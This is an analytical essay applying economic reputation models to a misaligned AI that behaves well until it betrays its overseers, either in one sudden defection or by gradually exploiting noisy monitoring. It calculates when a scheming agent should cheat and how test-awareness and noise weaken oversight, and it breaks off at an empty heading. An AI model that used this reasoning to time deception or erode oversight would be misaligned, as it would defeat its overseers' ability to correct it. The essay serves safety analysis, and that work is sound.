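# Sudden Defection and Gradual Exploitation of Trust by a Misaligned AI

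## Hidden aims, trust and two ways to betray it

Sudden defection and gradual exploitation are two ways an AI system with hidden aims could betray the people who rely on it. In sudden defection, the system behaves well until it commits one large betrayal that reveals its aims. In gradual exploitation, it commits many small breaches, each so much like an ordinary mistake that nobody infers those aims from it. Research in economics and AI safety bears on the choice between them. Economists have built mathematical models of reputation since the early 1980s, often using the example of a firm that can cheat its customers. Some of these models predict when a cheater will strike once and when it will cheat a little at a time. AI safety researchers have described how people could lose control of advanced AI through a sudden takeover or a slow erosion of human oversight.

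### Judging an AI by its conduct

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research for policymakers, calls an AI system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Misalignment can go unnoticed for a long time. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. The agent could have learned to get the coin or to go to that place, and its behavior during training would have been the same either way. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

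That agent was not misleading anyone. A system that understands its situation and has a reason to look better than it is poses a harder problem. Tools that inspect a model's internal computations might expose it, but the current ones lack robustness and reliability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The overseer, the party that decides how far to trust the AI, therefore has to judge the AI mostly by its conduct. But models can now often detect that they are being tested, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that test results have become less trustworthy as a result.

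In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined researchers testing an AI in a sandbox, isolated from the outside world. As the AI gets smarter, its behaviour inspires more confidence, so they conclude that it is safe and let it out. Bostrom called what follows the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong. The good record does not protect the researchers, because an AI that intended to strike later would have produced the same record. The turn does not require a long-standing plan. An AI that aims to make its sponsor happy might do so through honest work for years, until it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

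Scheming is the planned version, in which a model behaves well in training or under oversight in order to gain power later for other aims. Some definitions are broader. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, counts any covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, whether or not the model seeks power. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) is the fullest treatment. His main reason for concern is that doing well in training may be a good way to gain power whatever the model wants it for, so a very wide range of aims would lead to the same good conduct. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human level, understands its own situation and is trained with standard methods. He also saw reasons for comfort. Training might keep changing the model's aims despite its good conduct, which would spoil the plan,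 and the extra planning might reduce the performance that training rewards.

The experimental evidence for such a serious claim is still thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of dangerous properties in AI models and rated strategic deception "weakly plausible". The rating reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, and covers only models available up to mid-2025.

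### Two possible types of agent

Economists handle hidden aims by assuming that the overseer has a short list of the types of agent it might face and assigns a probability to each. The simplest list has two types. A commitment type always plays one fixed strategy, here honest behaviour. A strategic type behaves well only when that serves its own aims. Economists usually call it the "normal" type, since it is normal for a firm to look after its profits. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) treats the commitment type as an agent with no payoffs that mechanically plays its strategy, so it need not be virtuous. For an AI, the commitment type most naturally corresponds to a model whose training worked as the developers intended.

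The agent's reputation is then the probability the overseer assigns to its being the commitment type. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, but it specifies what an agent with hidden aims can use. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, describe an agent's incentive to "build, maintain, or milk" a reputation, meaning an incentive to manipulate the overseer's beliefs about its type. Economists call gradual exploitation "milking" a reputation.

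How the number changes depends on what the overseer can see. Under perfect monitoring, the overseer learns exactly what the agent did after each round, while under imperfect monitoring it sees only a noisy sign of what the agent did. In Mailath's example, restaurant customers cannot watch the kitchen but can tell a good meal from a bad one, and effort makes a good meal more likely without guaranteeing it. Similarly, a bug in code that an AI wrote may be sabotage or an honest mistake, since even careful work sometimes contains bugs.

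The difference between perfect and imperfect monitoring matters because it determines whether an overseer can get conclusive evidence of cheating, meaning an observation that honest behaviour could not have produced. Under perfect monitoring, a single act of cheating is conclusive. In the standard models of imperfect monitoring, no observation is conclusive, because anything the overseer might see after cheating could also appear after honest behaviour. Real oversight is presumably somewhere in between, since logs record some actions exactly but the overseer can judge much of the work only by its results.

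### A game of trust

A small game from *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) is enough to quantify this. The paper states the game abstractly, and the labels below adapt it to an AI agent and its overseer. In each period, the agent chooses to be honest or to cheat. Simultaneously, the overseer chooses to trust the agent, for instance by giving it wide access and light review, or to withhold trust.

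| | Overseer trusts | Overseer withholds trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent is honest** | agent 2, overseer 3 | agent 0, overseer 2 |
| **Agent cheats** | agent 3, overseer 0 | agent 1, overseer 1 |

If the overseer trusts the agent, the agent gets 3 for cheating and 2 for honesty. If the overseer withholds trust, the agent gets 1 for cheating and 0 for honesty. Either way, cheating gets the agent exactly 1 more in the current round, so a strategic agent cheats if the game is played only once. An overseer who knows this withholds trust, and each side gets 1. Both would have preferred trust and honesty, which would have given the agent 2 and the overseer 3.

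The overseer's choice depends on the probability *h* that the agent is honest. Trusting the agent gives the overseer 3 if the agent is honest and 0 if it cheats, an average of 3*h*. Withholding trust gives the overseer 2 if the agent is honest and 1 if it cheats, an average of 2*h* + (1 − *h*), or 1 + *h*. Trust is the better choice when 3*h* is greater than 1 + *h*, which means *h* must be greater than one half. At exactly one half, the overseer is indifferent.

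The 50 percent threshold depends on the payoffs, which are assumed. It is 50 percent because the overseer loses 1 by trusting wrongly (it gets 0 instead of the 1 that caution would have brought) and gains 1 by trusting rightly (3 instead of 2). If it lost 9 by trusting wrongly and the gain stayed at 1, it would need 90 percent confidence to trust the AI. An overseer that hands an AI control of a power grid should arguably use a threshold closer to 90 percent.

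The threshold applies to *h*, the probability that the agent will act honestly this time. This can be higher than the agent's reputation, because a strategic agent may also act honestly. Suppose the reputation is 20 percent. If the overseer expects a strategic agent to always cheat, *h* is also 20 percent and the overseer does not trust the agent. If it expects a strategic agent to behave honestly half the time, *h* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent, and it does. So an agent that the overseer strongly suspects can still win trust, provided the overseer believes that the agent has reason to behave for now.

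Any such reason has to lie in the future, because an agent always earns more today by cheating. The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the agent gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 now, and the same payoff ten periods away is worth about 0.35. An agent with a factor close to 1 is patient. Economists usually multiply the discounted total by one minus the discount factor, which puts it on the same scale as the table. An agent that earns 2 in every period forever then has a total payoff of 2.

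The original game overstates the agent's chances by simplifying the overseer into a succession of short-lived overseers. Each can read the public record but acts only once and cares only about its own period. A company that plans to use an AI for years could do better, for example by accepting a loss today on a test that reveals something about the agent. However, Cripps and colleagues give conditions under which their main result still holds with a long-lived overseer.

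### How evidence changes a reputation

The overseer revises the agent's reputation by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is simplest with odds, where a probability of 20 percent becomes odds of 1 to 4:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation from a commitment type ÷ chance of it from a strategic type)*

In an example from Mailath and Samuelson, honest behaviour produces a good sign with probability 2/3 and cheating does so with probability 1/3. Suppose the reputation starts at 20 percent and the overseer is sure that a strategic agent would cheat. A good sign is then twice as likely from the commitment type as from the strategic type, so seeing one doubles the odds from 1:4 to 2:4 and raises the reputation to one third. The overseer needs 50 percent here, which a second good sign would reach exactly. A bad first sign would instead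 have halved the odds to 1:8 and lowered the reputation to about 11 percent.

Two special cases are important in what follows. If the overseer observes something that a commitment type could never have produced, which is called conclusive evidence, the top of the ratio is zero and the reputation falls to zero at once, however high it was before. If the overseer expects both types to behave alike, the ratio is 1 whatever happens, and the reputation does not change. An overseer therefore learns nothing about an agent's type from a thousand flawless tasks if a schemer would have done all of them flawlessly too. Carlsmith makes this point about tests in words, and the formula shows that it holds however long the record is.

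### Two paths of reputation

Suppose an agent is strategic and starts with a reputation of 80 percent. Under perfect monitoring it can imitate the commitment type exactly, and if the overseer expects it to, its reputation stays at 80 percent for as long as the imitation lasts. (The reputation can rise early on if the overseer also suspects other types. In one of Mailath's examples, the overseer considers a type that always cheats. The first honest act rules that type out and raises the agent's reputation, which then stays constant while the imitation continues.) On the day the agent cheats, it earns 3 instead of the 2 it would have earned by being honest, and its reputation drops to zero. This one-step drop from a steady reputation is called sudden defection.

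Now suppose the overseer sees only the noisy signs and the agent cheats one time in ten, as the overseer suspects a strategic agent would. The agent's average payoff while trusted rises from 2 to 2.1. Its chance of producing a good sign falls from 66.7 percent to 63.3 percent, which is hard to notice. A bad sign lowers the reputation from 80 percent to about 78, and a good one raises it to about 81. Under this gradual exploitation, the reputation rises and falls with a slight downward trend, and no single step would alarm anyone. Cripps and colleagues prove that a strategic agent under this kind of monitoring cannot keep its reputation forever, but losing it may take a long time.

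### Two threat models

A threat model is an account of how a harm would come about. Sudden defection suggests a threat model of sudden takeover, in which an AI, or several acting together, behaves acceptably until it can win and then puts itself beyond correction in one move. Its overseers' records would look fine until the day it acts. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, imagine such a system releasing engineered pathogens while its cyberattacks knock out communication networks and autonomous weapons.

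Gradual exploitation suggests that control would erode gradually. The agent keeps slightly more access than a task needs, or leaves a safeguard a little weaker than it found it. No single act is decisive, but at some point the overseers discover that they can no longer correct the agent. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recounts that early AI safety literature mostly treated loss of control as a threshold that a system either crosses or does not, and also describes a view in which loss of control accumulates through drift and dependency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* goes further and calls gradual emergence the most likely course. In the institute's *Q&A* (2026) on that work, co-author Mariami Tkeshelashvili says human oversight is already eroding. Her examples, though, are of models deceiving evaluators or modifying code to avoid shutdown in research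 settings. These are separate acts of defiance that would fit the early stages of either sudden defection or gradual exploitation.

Some slow losses of control involve no betrayal. Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems work against oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because of competitive pressure or strong trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to supervise. In the closely related idea of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence through ordinary economic and political pressures, and no AI needs to plan it. The game above does not cover an AI with no hidden aims, so "gradual erosion of control" here means the kind that an agent causes by using up trust.

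The patterns also match the threat models less closely than their names suggest. Grey and Segerie allow for a treacherous turn in which the AI, once strong enough, gradually steers institutions towards its own goals while still appearing to serve human interests. Conversely, an agent might spend years on small breaches that prepare for a single large one. Its overseers would then experience a sudden takeover and discover the earlier breaches only when they went back through the logs.

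## Why visible betrayal comes late and all at once

Under perfect monitoring, an agent that cheats loses its whole reputation, whether it takes a little or a lot. It therefore has little to gain from small breaches. If it is going to cheat at all, it should wait for an opportunity worth that loss and then take as much as it can.

### The price of one cheat

In the endless version of the running game, the overseer never trusts the agent again once it has cheated, and each side then gets 1 per period. An honest agent gets 2 in every period, while an agent that cheats gets 3 today and 1 in every later period. Cheating therefore gains the agent 1 today and loses it 1 in each later period. With a discount factor of *δ*, the future losses add up to *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + … = *δ*/(1 − *δ*). The agent does at least as well by staying honest when this sum is at least 1, which means *δ* must be at least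 one half.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the lost trust is worth 9, so the agent would pass up a cheat that gained it 0.1 or even 8 but take one that gained it 10.

Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, derives a similar condition for an opportunistic government that can either tax output at a fixed rate or confiscate all of it. If the government's type never changes, households that have seen one confiscation produce nothing from then on. The government then compares tax revenue forever with a single seizure. At a tax rate of 30 percent, it keeps imitating an honest government if its discount factor is above 0.7. (Phelan's main result is for governments whose type can change, and there the imitation breaks down.)

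In the endless game, an agent with a discount factor below one half cheats immediately and a more patient one never cheats, so the game taken literally doesn't predict a late betrayal. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, also show that an endless game of this kind has many other equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing its own), so the prediction isn't unique. For a betrayal to follow a long good record, something about the future has to change along the way, and the simplest such change is an end date.

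### Working backwards from a known end

Suppose both sides know that the game lasts 100 periods, and the overseer is certain that the agent is strategic. In period 100 the agent has no future trust to protect, so it would cheat if trusted, and the overseer therefore withholds trust. Nothing the agent does in period 99 can change that, so it would cheat in period 99 too. The same argument applies to every earlier period, so the overseer never trusts the agent.

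The economist Reinhard Selten found this conclusion paradoxical in the case of a chain store that faces one potential local competitor after another. Intuitively, the store should fight the first few with costly price cuts to scare off the rest, but the backward argument implies that it never fights.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by assuming that the competitors see a small chance that the store benefits from fighting. Milgrom and Roberts, who reached the same result independently, trace the paradox to an assumption of common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the store would rather not fight, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that the store might still fight even if every competitor knew its true preferences, because the competitors might be unsure whether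 the others knew. By the same logic, a strategic AI might keep behaving well even if each of its overseers privately knew it was misaligned.

Fighting plays the same role for the store as honesty does for the agent, since it gives up some payoff now to preserve a reputation. The solution applies to the running game almost unchanged. In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) worked out a case where the agent's payoffs are exactly those of the running game. A board fills a post for five terms, each time choosing between a safe, mediocre candidate and a more effective one who may secretly favour a policy the board dislikes. The board initially believes there is a one-third probability that the effective candidate is sincere, and it will choose that candidate only if the chance of good conduct is at least 50 percent.

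In the fifth term an insincere candidate cheats, so the board appoints the candidate only if the reputation has reached 50 percent by then. The fourth term is the interesting one:

- If the board expected an insincere candidate to behave for certain, good conduct would teach it nothing. The reputation would stay at one third, the board would choose someone else for the fifth term, and the candidate would have given up 1 for nothing.
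- If the board expected an insincere candidate to cheat for certain, good conduct would prove sincerity. The candidate could then give up 1 in the fourth term, win the fifth term for sure and cheat in it for a gain of 2 (3 instead of 1). So the candidate would behave after all.

Neither expectation can be right, so an insincere candidate must randomise, behaving with probability one half in the fourth term. Good conduct then raises the candidate's reputation from one third to one half, which leaves the board indifferent between appointing the candidate for the fifth term and not. The board appoints with probability one half, so the expected gain from behaving is 2 × ½ = 1, equal to what the candidate gives up by behaving. In the first three terms, the candidate behaves for certain.

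The general rule follows by repeating this argument. Let *k* be the number of periods left, counting the current one, and *r* the agent's reputation. The overseer trusts the agent if *r* is above (1/2)^*k* and is indifferent if the two are equal. A strategic agent is honest for certain if *r* is already at least *c* = (1/2)^(*k*−1), the reputation at which the overseer will be indifferent next period. Otherwise it is honest with probability

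*x* = *r*(1 − *c*) / ((1 − *r*)*c*).

This is the probability at which an honest act raises the reputation to exactly *c*, by Bayes' rule. The overall chance of honesty is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*x* = *r*/*c*. It is above one half exactly when *r* is above (1/2)^*k*, which confirms the overseer's rule.

### When the agent strikes

Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the agent is the commitment type. This lies between (1/2)^7, about 0.8 percent, and (1/2)^6, about 1.6 percent, so the strategic type starts to randomise with seven periods left. The rule gives the following numbers for an agent that has not cheated so far. The last column gives the probability, at the outset, that a strategic agent would first cheat in that period.

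| Periods left | Reputation | Chance overseer trusts | Chance strategic agent is honest | Chance first cheat comes here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 1% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 7 | 1% | 100% | 64% | 36% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 50% | 49% | 32% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 50% | 48% | 16% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 50% | 47% | 8% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 43% | 4% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 33% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1% |

The number of periods in which a strategic agent might betray its overseer does not depend on the length of the game. If the overseer is 99 percent sure that the agent is strategic, the agent still behaves perfectly until the last seven periods, whether the game lasts 100 periods or 1,000. In Kreps and Wilson's example, the chance that the agent is not strategic is one in a thousand, and the final stretch is ten periods. For a chance of one in a million, it would be 20.

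Both sides benefit from this arrangement for a long time. Over 100 periods the strategic agent earns 195, compared with 100 if the overseer had been certain of its type. The overseer gets 3 instead of 1 in each of the first 93 periods, and Salonen and Wiberg remark that their board is happier not knowing whom it has appointed. That is true only if the final cheat does no more harm than the payoff table allows, which is a poor assumption for an AI that could do lasting damage.

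The betrayal is sudden, because an agent that has cheated once has no reputation left to protect and cheats in every remaining period. Its timing is random, but it is most likely to start seven periods before the end, and about 85 percent of strategic agents will have cheated before the last four periods begin. An agent that starts with a reputation of 50 percent or more instead behaves well until the last period and then cheats for certain, so the agents that overseers trust most betray them latest.

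It may seem odd for an agent to toss a coin over its most important decision. Milgrom and Roberts avoid this by giving the store a range of possible costs of fighting, which the competitors cannot see. Each possible store then fights while many markets remain and gives up at a definite point that depends on its cost. The competitors still can't predict when the store will give up, but only because they don't know its cost. This seems the more natural way to model an AI, whose overseers would not know how much it valued what it could gain by cheating.

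The timing of the betrayal also depends on how cautious the overseer is. If the overseer needs 90 percent confidence before it trusts the agent, 0.9 replaces the one half in the rule. With the same 1 percent prior, the strategic agent then starts to randomise about 44 periods before the end. The chance of a first cheat in each period of that phase is roughly 10 percent, compared with roughly 50 percent under the original threshold. The overseer with the most to lose therefore faces a longer dangerous phase and is less able to predict when in that phase the betrayal will come.

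These are counts of periods, not lengths of time. In Kreps and Wilson's model, if the store and its competitor play more often for proportionally smaller stakes, the final phase still contains the same number of rounds, so it shrinks towards the last instant of the game. The seven periods in the table would last seven months if an overseer reviewed an AI's conduct monthly, and seven hours if the review were hourly. More frequent review would therefore postpone the betrayal but not prevent it.

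Salonen and Wiberg find that withholding trust early on does not make a strategic agent give up and reveal itself, because the agent expects trust to return in the next period and so keeps behaving well. Kreps and Wilson also find that their equilibrium is the same whether the store meets many competitors once each or one competitor many times, so an overseer gains no advantage here just by being long-lived.

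### Friends, enemies and the size of the stakes

Every period so far has been worth the same amount, but *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies relationships in which some occasions matter more than others. A decision maker must choose whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain, such as an adviser with private information. The adviser may be a friend, who shares the decision maker's aims, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Assurances are useless because an enemy would give the same ones. An adviser becomes credible only by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, or by performing useful services. An enemy therefore acts like a friend until it gains more by exploiting the trust than by keeping it. Sobel uses this to explain why long-term arrangements can survive without binding contracts, since the value of being trusted again gives each party a reason to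 cooperate.

Bayes' rule shows why the information has to be valuable. Suppose the adviser's reputation for being a friend is 50 percent. A true report on a trivial matter leaves it at 50 percent, since an enemy would tell the truth too. But if an enemy would lie half the time about an important matter, a true report about it raises the reputation to 67 percent.

The stakes also determine when a strategic agent cheats. Suppose the running game lasts six periods with no discounting, and the agent's reputation is 80 percent, high enough for the overseer to trust it until it cheats. With equal stakes, it cheats in the sixth period. If all the payoffs in the fourth period are ten times larger, cheating in that period gains the agent 10 more than honesty would. Staying honest would preserve only two more periods of trust, worth 1 in the fifth period and 2 in the sixth, when it would cheat anyway,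 so the agent cheats in the fourth period. Any multiple above 3 would bring the betrayal forward.

The timing of betrayal depends on the size of today's opportunity compared with everything trust will bring later. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find the same logic in a game where the party who may have a hidden bias receives advice instead of giving it. If larger stakes lie ahead, which the parties can choose to arrange, a biased party may act against its own interest early on to keep the advice coming. Betrayal can also become tempting without an unusual opportunity if trust becomes less valuable. Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022) model an agent whose reputation is worth more at some times than at others, and when the stakes fall low enough, the agent is tempted to let the reputation go. An AI might therefore betray its overseers because it had just gained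 access to something important, or because it had learned that its role was about to shrink.

All of this assumes that the friend is reliably honest, which is not guaranteed. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes an adviser who shares the decision maker's aims but has a reason to lie to avoid looking biased. If the adviser cares enough about reputation, the advice carries no information. Similarly, an aligned AI might withhold a correct warning because a misaligned one would have had a motive to give it. The running game leaves this problem out because its commitment type is honest regardless of incentives.

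### Where the assumptions give way

These results depend heavily on the agent knowing the end date. Suppose the game has a 10 percent chance of ending after every period. The agent then has no last period to count back from, and the risk acts as extra discounting. A discount factor of 0.95 becomes 0.855, which is still well above one half, so honesty is still the agent's better choice in every period. Keeping the end date secret could remove the late betrayal, as long as the agent can't work the date out.

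But the game can also end without a date set in advance. For the agent, it is over as soon as the agent no longer needs anyone's trust, and a successful takeover would bring that about. The overseer can't keep this kind of ending secret, because the agent creates it. Bostrom's treacherous turn looks like a case of this, in which the final period arrives when the AI is strong enough not to need trust.

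Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, examine how an overseer could benefit from hiding from an AI whether it is being tested. The overseer tests the AI before deciding whether to deploy it. If a misaligned AI knows which tasks are tests, it can pass them all and misbehave once deployed, so the tests don't screen it out. If it can't tell tests from deployment and remembers none of its earlier choices, it has to behave well with the same probability every time. Suppose the AI gets a payoff of 3 from the bad action in deployment and −1 from the good one, and the overseer deploys it only if it passes all nine tests. Its best policy is then to behave well 67.5 percent of the time, which gives it about a 3 percent chance of being deployed. Chen and colleagues show that screening still works in the limit of many tests when the AI gets partial clues about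 whether it is being tested, provided the overseer can commit in advance to a testing policy. This is somewhat reassuring, given how often current models can recognise a test, though erasing an AI's memory between tasks would make it hard to use for long projects.

Another weakness of the argument is its treatment of punishment. In the running game, a caught agent still collects 1 per period. If the overseer could shut it down and leave it with nothing, the minimum discount factor that makes honesty the better choice in the endless game would fall from one half to one third. Shutdown would not deter cheating in the last period, because the agent would have no later payoffs to lose. A penalty of more than 1 imposed after the final cheat would make honesty the better choice throughout, and the late betrayal would disappear. Courts can impose such a penalty on a dishonest employee, but it is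 much less clear what could penalize an AI in this way. Chen and colleagues assume that the overseer cannot punish the AI and can only decline to deploy it.

Perfect observation is probably the least realistic assumption. Even an overseer that sees the act must be willing to judge the agent harshly for it. In Kreps and Wilson's worked example, the store starts with a reputation of 10 percent, and it fights only if a single early failure to fight would push that below about 6 percent. If the competitors were more forgiving, the store would give in. Developers who find a suspicious action in an AI's logs will often have an innocent explanation for it, such as an ambiguous instruction. When honest agents sometimes leave the same traces, an agent that cheats loses only part of its reputation, so it no longer has the same reason to wait for one large betrayal.

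## How noise lets an agent use up trust gradually

Noise lowers the expected loss from cheating. Suppose the agent's work turns out well 90 percent of the time when it is honest and 80 percent of the time when it cheats, and the overseer sees only the outcome. Cheating still gains the agent 1, but it adds only ten percentage points to the chance of a bad outcome. At a discount factor of 0.9, where future trust is worth 9, the agent would cheat even if the overseer withdrew trust forever after a single bad outcome, because the expected loss is a tenth of 9, or 0.9, which is less than the gain of 1.

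An overseer that follows Bayes' rule is usually more forgiving than that. If it expects a strategic agent to cheat every time, a bad outcome is twice as likely from the strategic type (20 percent) as from the commitment type (10 percent), so seeing one halves the odds that the agent is the commitment type. A good outcome multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.

| Reputation before | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
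|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 91.0% | 81.8% |
| 60% | 62.8% | 42.9% |

A bad outcome barely lowers an agent's reputation if it starts at 99 percent. If it starts at 60 percent, the same outcome lowers it below the 50 percent that the overseer requires, and the overseer stops trusting the agent.

The noise would be even more damaging if the overseer knew that the agent was strategic. To keep the agent honest, a bad outcome would have to reduce its payoff by at least 10, since cheating gains 1 and raises the chance of a bad outcome by 10 percentage points. But an honest agent also has bad outcomes 10 percent of the time, so it would lose an average of 1 per period to this penalty. That cancels the whole benefit of being trusted, which raises its payoff from 1 to 2. According to Cripps and colleagues, a patient agent of known type can earn at most 2 − (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*), where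 *p* and *q* are the chances of a good outcome after honesty and after cheating. This limit is 1 in the example, so trust there depends entirely on the overseer's doubt about the agent's type. If cheating led to good outcomes only half the time, the limit would be 1.75.

### The impermanence theorem

Cripps and colleagues prove that this doubt cannot last if the agent is in fact strategic. For a game that goes on forever, they make three assumptions:

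- Every outcome can follow every action, so no outcome is conclusive evidence.
- Different actions produce different frequencies of outcomes. An overseer that watched an agent do the same thing for long enough could work out what it was doing.
- The overseer has a single best response to the commitment type's action, and the two together are not an equilibrium of the one-period game. Honesty meets this condition in the running game, because the best response to honesty is trust and a trusted agent earns more by cheating.

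Under these assumptions, a strategic agent's reputation converges to zero with probability one in every equilibrium. This holds for any starting reputation short of certainty and any discount factor below 1.

The proof begins by assuming the opposite, that a strategic agent's reputation sometimes settles above zero, such as at 70 percent. The reputation must settle somewhere because the overseer always expects tomorrow's reputation to equal today's on average, and a probability with this property converges. It can't settle at 100 percent because an overseer that updates correctly doesn't become certain of something false.

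The agent's reputation can settle only at zero. Suppose it settled at a higher value. New outcomes would then barely move it, so the overseer must expect both types to produce good outcomes at nearly the same rate. This means the overseer expects the strategic type to be honest almost all the time, and therefore trusts the agent. The agent can read the same public record, so it knows that the overseer will keep trusting it for a long time, almost regardless of the next outcome. Cheating once then gains the agent 1 and loses it almost nothing, so it cheats. But that contradicts the overseer's expectation of honesty, so the reputation cannot have settled above zero.

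A shorter argument applies to equilibria in which both sides' behavior depends only on the agent's current reputation. Suppose the overseer were sure that even a strategic agent would be honest this period. Then no outcome could change the agent's reputation, or anything that happens later, so the agent would have no reason to be honest. A strategic agent must therefore cheat with some probability in every period, and the outcomes keep providing evidence that it is strategic. This argument fails under perfect monitoring, because the overseer can respond to the act of cheating itself.

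The proof doesn't cover an agent that doesn't discount the future at all, because tiny changes in the overseer's beliefs could matter to such an agent through their effects in the very distant future. This is a limiting case, but some people expect AI systems to be unusually patient. The theorem still applies to a very patient agent if it discounts the future even slightly, though its reputation may have to settle much more firmly before cheating becomes worthwhile.

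Noise can also come from the agent's own behavior. Cripps and colleagues point out that the theorem applies even under perfect monitoring if the commitment type itself behaves well only, say, three quarters of the time. A lapse that the overseer sees clearly is then still a noisy sign of the agent's type. This seems closer to current AI systems, whose logs may be complete but whose well-intentioned versions still take actions that they shouldn't.

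There is an exception when the commitment type is honest exactly half the time. The overseer in the running game is then indifferent between trusting it and not, so the overseer has no single best response. If monitoring is accurate enough, a patient strategic agent can imitate the commitment type forever and keep its reputation. The exception disappears if the commitment type is honest even slightly more than half the time.

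### A hundred periods of cheating

The speed of the decline is easiest to calculate with logarithms. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by some factor after each outcome, so it adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds. If a strategic agent behaves as the overseer expects a strategic agent to behave, the average change in the log odds per period is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of

*(chance from the strategic type) × ln(chance from the commitment type ÷ chance from the strategic type).*

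This sum is negative whenever the two types produce outcomes at different rates. For an agent that always cheats in the 90/80 example, it is

0.8 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.0942 − 0.1386 ≈ −0.044.

Four outcomes in five improve the agent's reputation a little, but the fifth does more damage than the other four repair.

A reputation of 99 percent corresponds to log odds of ln 99, or about 4.6, and a reputation of 50 percent to log odds of zero. At 0.044 per period, the fall from one to the other takes about 100 periods. The timing varies with luck, and in roughly three runs out of four trust would end between 40 and 200 periods after the cheating began. In 100 periods the overseer would see about 20 bad outcomes, compared with the 10 it would expect from an honest agent. By the time it lost the overseer's trust, the agent would have gained about 100 by cheating, compared with 1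 under perfect monitoring.

Raising the agent's starting reputation from 99 to 99.9 percent gives the agent only about 52 more periods, and raising it again to 99.99 percent adds another 52.

Constant cheating is only an illustration. The theory predicts that, in equilibrium, a strategic agent typically mixes honesty with cheating, and the overseer accounts for this when interpreting outcomes. A patient agent also has more reason to behave when its reputation is at 60 percent than at 99, since at 60 percent the next bad outcome could end trust. Mixing can greatly slow the decline in reputation. If the agent cheated one time in ten and the overseer expected this of a strategic agent, the log odds would fall by only about 0.0005 per period, and the same drop in reputation would take about 8,500 periods.

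### Why a temporary reputation is still valuable

The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1992 that a patient agent can profit a great deal from a reputation even if it is bound to disappear. As Mailath explains their result for the running game, a sufficiently patient strategic agent earns close to 2 per period or more in every equilibrium, as long as the overseer gives the commitment type any positive probability. In the 90/80 example, the agent could earn only 1 if the overseer knew its type, so even a small doubt on the overseer's part can roughly double the agent's payoff.

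Fudenberg and Levine calculated what the agent would get by being honest every time, since it must do at least that well in equilibrium. This gave them a lower bound on its payoff without having to work out its equilibrium behavior. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a short version of the argument for perfect monitoring. In the running game, the overseer withholds trust only if it thinks honesty is at most 50 percent likely. If it then sees the agent act honestly, the agent's reputation at least doubles by Bayes' rule. A reputation of 1 percent can double only six times without passing 100 percent, so the overseer would withhold trust from a consistently honest agent in at most six periods.

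Under noise, a consistently honest agent's reputation rises on average but not in every period. If the overseer expects strategic agents to cheat, honesty in the 90/80 example raises the log odds by an average of about 0.037 per period, so raising the agent's reputation from 1 to 50 percent takes about 125 periods. The agent earns nothing while it is honest but untrusted. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would never build its reputation this way, because a payoff 125 periods away is worth almost nothing to it. With a discount factor of 0.999, its total payoff would be between 1.7 and 1.8, and with 0.9999 it would be above 1.9.

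The agent can usually do better by cheating occasionally than by always being honest. Mailath notes that it earns 3 instead of 2 in the periods when it cheats, but that cheating eventually reveals its type. In the running game, the overseer is willing to trust anyone who is honest slightly more than half the time. If the overseer thinks the agent might be a commitment type that is honest only that often, a patient strategic agent can earn almost 2.5. An overseer that tolerates unreliable but well-meaning agents therefore lets a strategic agent cheat more.

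This is compatible with the impermanence theorem because the two results hold different things fixed. Fudenberg and Levine take the starting reputation as given and ask how patient the agent must be to profit from it. Cripps and colleagues take the agent's patience as given and let time pass until the reputation is too low for that agent to profit from it. Wolitzky adds that an agent's average payoff depends mainly on roughly the first 1/(1 − *δ*) periods, or 1,000 periods for a discount factor of 0.999. If trust collapsed permanently after 5,000 periods, that average would fall by less than 0.01.

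The overseers have more reason to care when the collapse comes. If the agent is patient enough, every equilibrium of the running game begins with a long stretch of almost uninterrupted honesty and trust, in which each overseer gets close to 3. Overseers who arrive after the collapse may get only 1. Cripps and colleagues remark that overseers may therefore have definite preferences about their place in the queue. Similarly, early users of an AI system could have a good experience that is a poor guide to what later users will get.

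### Market insiders and secret preparations

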